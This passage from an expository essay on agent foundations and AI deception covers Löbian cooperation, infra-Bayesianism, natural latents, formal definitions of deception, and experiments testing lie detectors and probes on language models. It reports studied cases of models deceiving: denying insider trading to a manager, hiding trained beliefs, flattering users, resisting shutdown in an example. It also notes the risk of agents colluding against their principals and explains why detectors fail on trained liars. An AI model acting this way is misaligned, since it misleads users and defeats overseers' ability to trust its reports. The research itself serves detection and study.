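Now let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. From the programs' code, □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both parts, so

□(A and B) → (A and B).

Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Neither owner could gain by substituting another program. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so the substitute could never get 3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same result.

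The outcome depends on how the rule is worded. If two programs cooperate unless they find a proof that the other defects, both defect, even though this rule looks more generous. The same argument shows this, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof needs a stronger system than Peano arithmetic. FairBot, for example, defects against a program that always defects only if arithmetic does not prove the false statement that the program cooperates. Showing that it doesn't requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic cannot prove about itself. For programs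 that act only on provability in this way, a computer can calculate which ones will cooperate with each other, and two of the researchers wrote software that does this.

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, considers versions of FairBot that check only proofs up to length k. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. According to Levine, researchers have since proved a version in Lean and automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Nobody has yet found an explicit value of k that is large enough. A program can instead cooperate outright 1% of the time and otherwise run the opponent's code and copy its choice. Two such programs simulate each other to a depth of about 100 on average and then stop.

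These results apply when one program can prove facts about another's behaviour. A language model consists mostly of learned numbers, and nobody can prove how one will act in a negotiation. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code might cooperate against the people they work for.

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent that reasons about its own actions to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If P has a proof, a long enough search finds it and the program takes the $5. The second half of P is then true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. This reasoning proves □P → P (if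 P is provable, then P is true), so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

The flaw is in how "if" is interpreted. The program has to calculate what would happen if it took an action that it provably does not take, and there is no agreed definition of this kind of "if".

A similar problem affects an agent that wants to build a successor. Before trusting the successor's proofs, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, this means proving □φ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem the agent could then prove every statement, including false ones. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI found ways around this in special cases, but considered the general problem only partly solved. Logical inductors trust their later prices, which suggests probabilities may be easier to work with here than proofs.

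### Beliefs as sets of distributions

An agent much smaller than its world will usually have no hypothesis that is exactly right, and updating by Bayes's rule can then fail to settle its beliefs. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. When heads lead by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails and has no upper limit, so the agent keeps moving from near certainty in one wrong hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

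In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. One hypothesis might be that the chance of heads is between one third and two thirds on every toss of a coin, with no probabilities assigned to the values within that range. The agent judges each option by its worst expected result within the set. Under this hypothesis, it would pay up to a third of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for one that pays $1 on tails.

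Economists had studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, but it leads to inconsistency when the agent learns something. In an example adapted from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before the draw, a ticket that pays $1 for black or yellow is worth 2/3 of a dollar, while one that pays $1 for red or yellow might be worth only 1/3, so the agent prefers the first. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. Both tickets would have paid for yellow, so this should not affect the choice. But if the agent applies Bayes's rule to each distribution separately, the probability of black might now be 0, while that of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to preferring the second ticket.

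Kosoy and Appel keep the original probabilities and add a constant for what the agent would have received in the outcomes it has ruled out. If b is the original probability of black, the original probability of yellow is 2/3 − b. The ticket for black or yellow is still worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3. The other ticket is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent's preference stays the same. An agent that updates this way keeps to the plan it would have made in advance. This can also help when others predict its behaviour, because they may be responding to the plan.

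So far the theory mainly offers guarantees for idealised learners. In 2024, for instance, Kosoy proved limits on how much a gambler loses while learning which of several slot machines is best, when each machine has a set of possible distributions rather than a single one. The worst case can also be a poor guide to choosing actions, because if every action might end in the same disaster, they all look equally bad.

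### Concepts that two minds share

An AI system and its developers may predict the world equally well but use different concepts, in which case an instruction in the developers' terms might have no equivalent in the system's. Levine describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's natural latents as a first answer to the question of when one's concepts must be translatable into the other's.

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its data, such as the bias of a bent coin. It is natural if separate parts of the data are independent given the latent, and each part on its own is enough to determine it. For 2,000 tosses of the coin, split into two halves, the bias roughly meets both conditions. Once the bias is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

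Suppose another model explains the same tosses with a different latent, M, which also makes the halves independent. Either half is enough to work out the bias. The two estimates are independent given M, so they can always match only if M fixes their value. M therefore determines the bias, and anyone who uses M can translate the original concept. The theorem also covers approximate cases, with errors measured in bits.

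Natural latents do not always exist. For example, a binary digit and a copy with an 11% chance of being wrong don't have one. The two are related, but no quantity that varies can be worked out exactly from each digit separately. A constant can be, but it doesn't make the digits independent. With hundreds of noisy copies of the same digit, by contrast, the digit can be worked out almost perfectly from either half of the copies.

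Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) approaches the question through storage. Roughly, the aim is to file information so that someone who needs only some of the data has to read little else. If two documents share a passage, one can store the passage once and the rest of each document separately. The stored pieces serve as concepts, and the problem is to determine when two efficient ways of filing the same data must contain matching pieces. Both theories start from known probabilities, and applying them to a language model would also require deciding which variables in the network to compare.

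### Boundaries and agents made of agents

The theories of goals and beliefs took the boundary between an agent and its world for granted. Critch has proposed a definition that divides the world into an inside, an outside and a boundary, with one part of the boundary for sensing and another for acting. In a thermostat, these might be the circuit, the room, the temperature sensor and the switch. The division works well if the outside has little direct influence on the inside or on the acting part. The measure of this influence is the number of bits that the present state of the outside adds to a prediction of the next state of the inside and the acting part, given the present state of everything else. It is zero for a perfect boundary and large if someone heats the circuit with a blowtorch.

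This definition uses only Shannon's information and the theory of causal models. It does not by itself distinguish agents from other objects, since a stone's surface also shields its interior. One still has to choose which variables to divide up, and the definition fits badly when an agent moves or copies itself, because its boundary is then made up of different variables.

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (2020) allow the same world to be divided into agent and environment in many ways. A frame is a table with a row for each option of the agent, a column for each state of its environment, and the resulting world in each cell. Suppose a vault opens only if two guards both turn their keys. If both guards together count as the agent, it can make sure the vault opens. If one guard is the agent and the other belongs to the environment, the agent can only make sure the vault stays shut. Mathematicians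 call such tables Chu spaces and have studied them with category theory since the late 1970s. Garrabrant used the maps between them to define when one agent is part of another. The frames contain no probabilities or goals, so they describe only what an agent could do.

Existing mathematics partly covers the goals of groups. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility with the same beliefs, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The result no longer holds when beliefs differ. Suppose two business partners can fight for control of their company, and the winner gains 1 while the loser loses 2. Each is 80% sure of winning and expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so both want to fight. A group that weights them equally would refuse, because the total is −1 whoever wins. The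 group therefore cannot both respect its members' unanimous wish and maximise the sum of their utilities.

This matters for AI if advanced systems turn out to be teams of agents, or if a single model contains parts with goals of their own. Critics reply that the parts of a mind or an AI system may not resemble agents, in which case such a theory would describe companies better than neural networks.

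### Borrowed and new mathematics

| Theory | Older mathematics | Made for the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | Turing's oracle machines (1939), Nash equilibrium (1950) | An oracle for programs that use the same oracle |
| Logical induction | Brouwer's theorem (about 1911), betting arguments for probability (1920s and 1930s), polynomial time (1960s) | The rule that no efficient trader can exploit the prices |
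| FairBot | Gödel's self-referring sentences (1931), Löb's theorem (1955) | The programs and a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Worst-case choice over sets of distributions (1980s) | An update rule that includes ruled-out outcomes |
| Natural latents and condensation | Shannon's entropy (1948) | Conditions under which concepts translate |
| Boundaries | Shannon's information (1948), causal models (1980s) | Separate sensing and acting parts |
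| Cartesian frames | Category theory (1945), Chu spaces (1970s) | The use of Chu spaces to represent agents |

Most of the new work consists of definitions that rely on older deep theorems. Logical induction is the clearest case. Its criterion combines the theory of computation with the betting arguments of Frank Ramsey and de Finetti, and the proof that prices meeting the criterion exist uses Brouwer's theorem. All of this was available by the late 1960s, when Ian Hacking and others were already working on the problem, but they had not decided to protect beliefs only against bets that an efficient program can find. The lag of about half a century resembles Shannon's case more than Einstein's.

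Reflective oracles fit the second check better. Attempts to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem repeatedly failed because of self-reference, and an oracle that can answer at random fixes this. But the ingredients of reflective oracles were also decades old by 2015.

The program that takes $5 is different because researchers have no accepted definition of what would have happened if it had taken the $10, although they can say exactly where its reasoning goes wrong. Until someone proposes a definition, nobody can tell whether the existing fixed-point theorems are enough to show that the definition can be satisfied.

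## Defining deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a mathematical definition of deception in 2023. It makes precise an idea from philosophy, that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to believe something false that one does not believe oneself. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

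1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

A computer can check all three conditions in a small game. They are much harder to check in a language model, because somebody first has to establish what the model believes and intends.

### Belief and intention in a game

Ward and colleagues use structural causal games, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents and use arrows to show what each agent knows when it decides. The theory assumes that the policies the agents choose form a Nash equilibrium.

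Belief and intention are then defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it observed that φ is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. The outcome counts as the reason if the alternative would be at least as good for the agent were the outcome to happen anyway.

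*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under the paper's test, Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The test also counts steps towards a goal as intended. If a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee, it intends to stay on, and if a chatbot misleads a tester to get a high score, it intends to mislead.

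Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a bluff. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows which it is, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the target does not attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

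In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The target learns nothing from seeing a defence, but not attacking is the right choice 90% of the time. If fewer than half of all signallers were strong, the target would do better to attack, and the bluff would fail.

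Suppose the signaller is weak. The target would attack if it knew this, and would not attack if it knew the signaller was strong. Since it does not attack, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target would never attack, a weak signaller would do better to retreat, for a total of 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. Finally, the signaller defends whatever type it observes itself to be, so it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

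Oddly, the last step implies that even a strong signaller does not count as believing that it is strong, because its behaviour does not depend on its type. The third condition therefore covers a speaker who ignores whether φ is true as well as one who knows it is false. That seems right for a salesman who calls every car reliable without checking. But an agent that hides a belief perfectly looks the same as one that has no belief. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out, nobody can identify an agent's belief about φ from behaviour that does not respond to φ.

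Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition in training. Their games are tiny, so their program could check each new policy in every possible situation and reject it if it was deceptive. In the bluffing game, the signaller learned the best honest policy, which is to defend only when strong. Another method, which trained the signaller as if it could not influence the target, did equally well in that game but failed in a second one, where the signaller could gain only by giving advice.

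### Error, concealment and lying

The definition separates deception from error and from some kinds of concealment. A chatbot that repeats a wrong date it would itself rely on is only mistaken, because the third condition fails. A car seller who refuses to discuss the engine may be concealing a fault, but if the buyer remains unsure and pays for an inspection, the second condition fails because the buyer has no false belief.

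*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, whether or not anyone else believes it. Deception does not require lying, because the weak signaller deceives without stating anything, and a true but misleading statement can also deceive.

### Definitions without intention

Some researchers prefer not to attribute intentions to machines. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), adapts a definition from the study of animal signals. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's and responds rationally to that belief in a way that benefits, or might benefit, the signaller. The definition still refers to what the signaller believes, so it does not avoid mental terms altogether. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true, although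 the survey elsewhere describes deception as causing false beliefs.

The two definitions can therefore give different results. Suppose a chatbot wrongly believes that a shop is closed, but tells a user that it is open to get a better rating. The user finds the shop open and gives the rating. The chatbot deceived the user by the survey's definition, but not by Ward's, because the user's belief was true.

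A more important disagreement is over flattery, which the survey classifies as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, exclude it from the strategic deception they want to detect, because developers can measure and reduce flattery by ordinary testing. A chatbot might learn to praise every essay because users rated praise highly, and then keep doing so out of habit. Users would come to believe that weak essays are good, and the chatbot would get high ratings. But it would praise essays even if the ratings were guaranteed, so by the behavioural test it does not intend to affect them, although the training process that produced the habit did respond to ratings.

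Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a deceptive-looking output is weak evidence about what produced it. Suppose a system tosses one coin to decide whether to announce "I will trade on insider information" and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Someone judging only by the output would call this deceitful, but the second coin's result doesn't depend on whether a denial would mislead anyone. Ward's definition excludes the coins because they have no intentions. The survey excludes them because it also requires that a deceptive signal become more likely when it benefits the signaller.

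### What does a language model believe?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, which brings back the problem of inferring both from behaviour at once. In a conversation, a model's statements are also its only actions, so there may be no separate conduct to compare them with.

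Smith and colleagues distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a predator is watching. A dog that wants to play outside may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, simply because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. One could test whether the dog is more like the poker player by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similar tests on language models are difficult because changing the situation can also change what the model believes or lead it to role-play.

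In one benchmark, a model plays a secret service agent, the President asks it about a security breach, and a false reassurance counts as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer with "I snap to attention", as if writing a novel. Telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its assigned character. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

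Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, for beliefs that researchers might wrongly attribute to them. In one test, each model had to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. The models named various options when asked later. When the prompt specified the choice instead, they gave that option about 99.9% probability. A researcher who assumes the later answers report an earlier choice may therefore mistake the variation for changing beliefs or even a lie.

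Another experiment comes closer to Ward's test for intention. A simulated trading agent uses a secret tip about a merger, and a manager called Amy later asks whether it had inside information. Both models were more likely to deny this when the prompt stated that Amy did not already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence that the chance to mislead Amy affects the answer. But the effect depends heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, and only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

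The models' goals were less clear. Telling the agent to maximise returns made it more inclined to deny the tip, even when denial would forfeit the profit. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks suggested that the models did not reliably take in who would gain or lose. In another test, the agent was given a motive to hide the source. Also telling it to do so increased concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective that originated in a model itself. The origin of the objective matters for whether the model is an agent, but less for Amy, who would be misled either way.

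### Directions that predict and directions that matter

A capable deceiver might behave exactly like an honest system during tests, so many researchers look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and predicts that some property is present if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. In an example from Levine, a probe uses the activations for "The keys on the table" to predict that the subject is plural.

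A probe's success shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can replace the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction with its value for "The key on the table", and see whether the model now prefers "is" to "are". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a result that shows why such tests are necessary. Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, when few features are active at once, suitable networks with random weights let one read whether any two features are both active. A probe for "the model answered yes and the correct answer is no" might therefore succeed on a network that never learned to combine the two facts.

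Conversely, a direction can look right but not respond to the feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features' directions. A poorly trained autoencoder matched all 22 directions closely, but 17 of the matches never became active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained autoencoder.

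Some of these failures occur because the network stores two features in opposite directions. An autoencoder direction that points along one feature lies on the same line as the other, so it counts as a match for both, but it becomes active only for the first. An engineer could still change the second feature by pushing the activations along that direction, but the direction would be useless for monitoring it. Bal found one inactive match among seven in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

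### Recovering features that occur together

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But even when directions are well separated, the activations do not always determine which concepts are active. For example, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero. If each arrow stands for a concept, the activations are the same when all three concepts are active as when none is, so no method of reading the activations can distinguish the two cases.

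Compressed sensing gives conditions that rule out such collisions when the directions are known. If at most s of m concepts are active at once, and every combination of up to 2s directions roughly preserves lengths, then choosing the explanation with the smallest total strength recovers the active concepts exactly. Random directions meet this condition if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times s log(m/s), which is about 216 for a million concepts with 20 active at once. Linear probes need more dimensions. If a single linear map has to read every concept accurately in every combination, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as s².

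When the directions are unknown, as in a trained network, recovery theorems need further assumptions about how concepts occur. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that every concept is active equally often and independently of the others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the activations follow a particular statistical model, and proves that its method then recovers all the features, even when they outnumber the dimensions. In real networks, some concepts regularly occur together, and others lie along curves or take up several dimensions instead of a single direction.

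Concepts that occur together are a particular problem for detecting deception. Suppose a network has one direction for lying and another for role-play, and researchers collect lies by asking it to play dishonest characters. In their examples, both directions have strength 1 for lies and 0 for honest answers. A probe that reads lying, one that reads role-play and one that averages the two all classify these examples perfectly. On a lie told without role-play, they give 1, 0 and ½. More examples of the same kind would not show which probe is right. Researchers would need lies without role-play and role-play without lies, and a way to tell them apart.

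### Testing lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tried to obtain such examples. They note that a model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

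They therefore trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning. Some of these models believe that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, these models write "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. On new tasks of this kind, the more capable of two base models acted on its trained belief about the user's gender 78% of the time.

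Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors, scoring each by the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. On 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the median score fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe that reads the model's answer, from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads its reply to "did you lie?" The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected examples in which that reasoning revealed the model's belief.

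If one picks a lie and an honest answer at random, the first probe still gives the lie the higher score about 75% of the time, so it fails partly because its threshold no longer fits. Training was not the only cause, since the probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe did well in that test, which suggests that training did matter for that probe. An earlier study had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the study's code set the threshold, the figure fell to 73%.

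Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a belief is itself a form of lie detection. French grammar partly avoids this problem, because it reveals the belief in one setting while the detector has to find the lie in another. But if a model's hidden belief never affected anything researchers could observe, they could not confidently include it in a test.

### Three diagnoses

Ward's definition of deception can be written without new mathematics. Structural causal games date from 2023, the same year as the definition, but they combine the Nash equilibrium, introduced in 1950, with a theory of interventions developed mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. Both had been available for decades, so a lack of mathematics cannot explain why the definition came so late. Many researchers still do without a formal definition; according to Starace and colleagues, 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms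 in games gave none.

On the second check, attempts to read a model's concepts do fail when concepts occur together, and mathematics could repair that failure. The theorem Levine asks for about sparse autoencoders would help researchers judge whether they had found a direction for lying or for something that usually accompanies lying. But the theorem would assume that the network has true directions to find, and someone would still have to establish which of them, if any, represents a belief.

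Better measurement would help more than new mathematics with the failures that Cooney and colleagues found. Their detectors need examples with reliable labels, which no theorem can supply. For a given definition, researchers could make progress by checking the same belief in several independent ways, using evidence such as grammar, actions and the effects of changing the activations. Agreement between these checks would be good evidence, though it could not rule out a belief that affects none of them.

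Measurement cannot settle which definition to use. Everyone knows exactly how the coin-tossing system and the chatbot that flatters out of habit work, yet people can still disagree about whether their output is deceptive. Some questions about belief may not have a definite answer either. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home but may have no definite belief about which room it is in.

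Carnap would have allowed more than one definition. A regulator who wants to protect users from false beliefs has good reason to count flattery as deception. A developer who needs to know whether a model is hiding a goal from its testers needs a definition closer to Ward's, even though it is much harder to apply. Both can choose a definition now, without waiting for better theorems or detectors.
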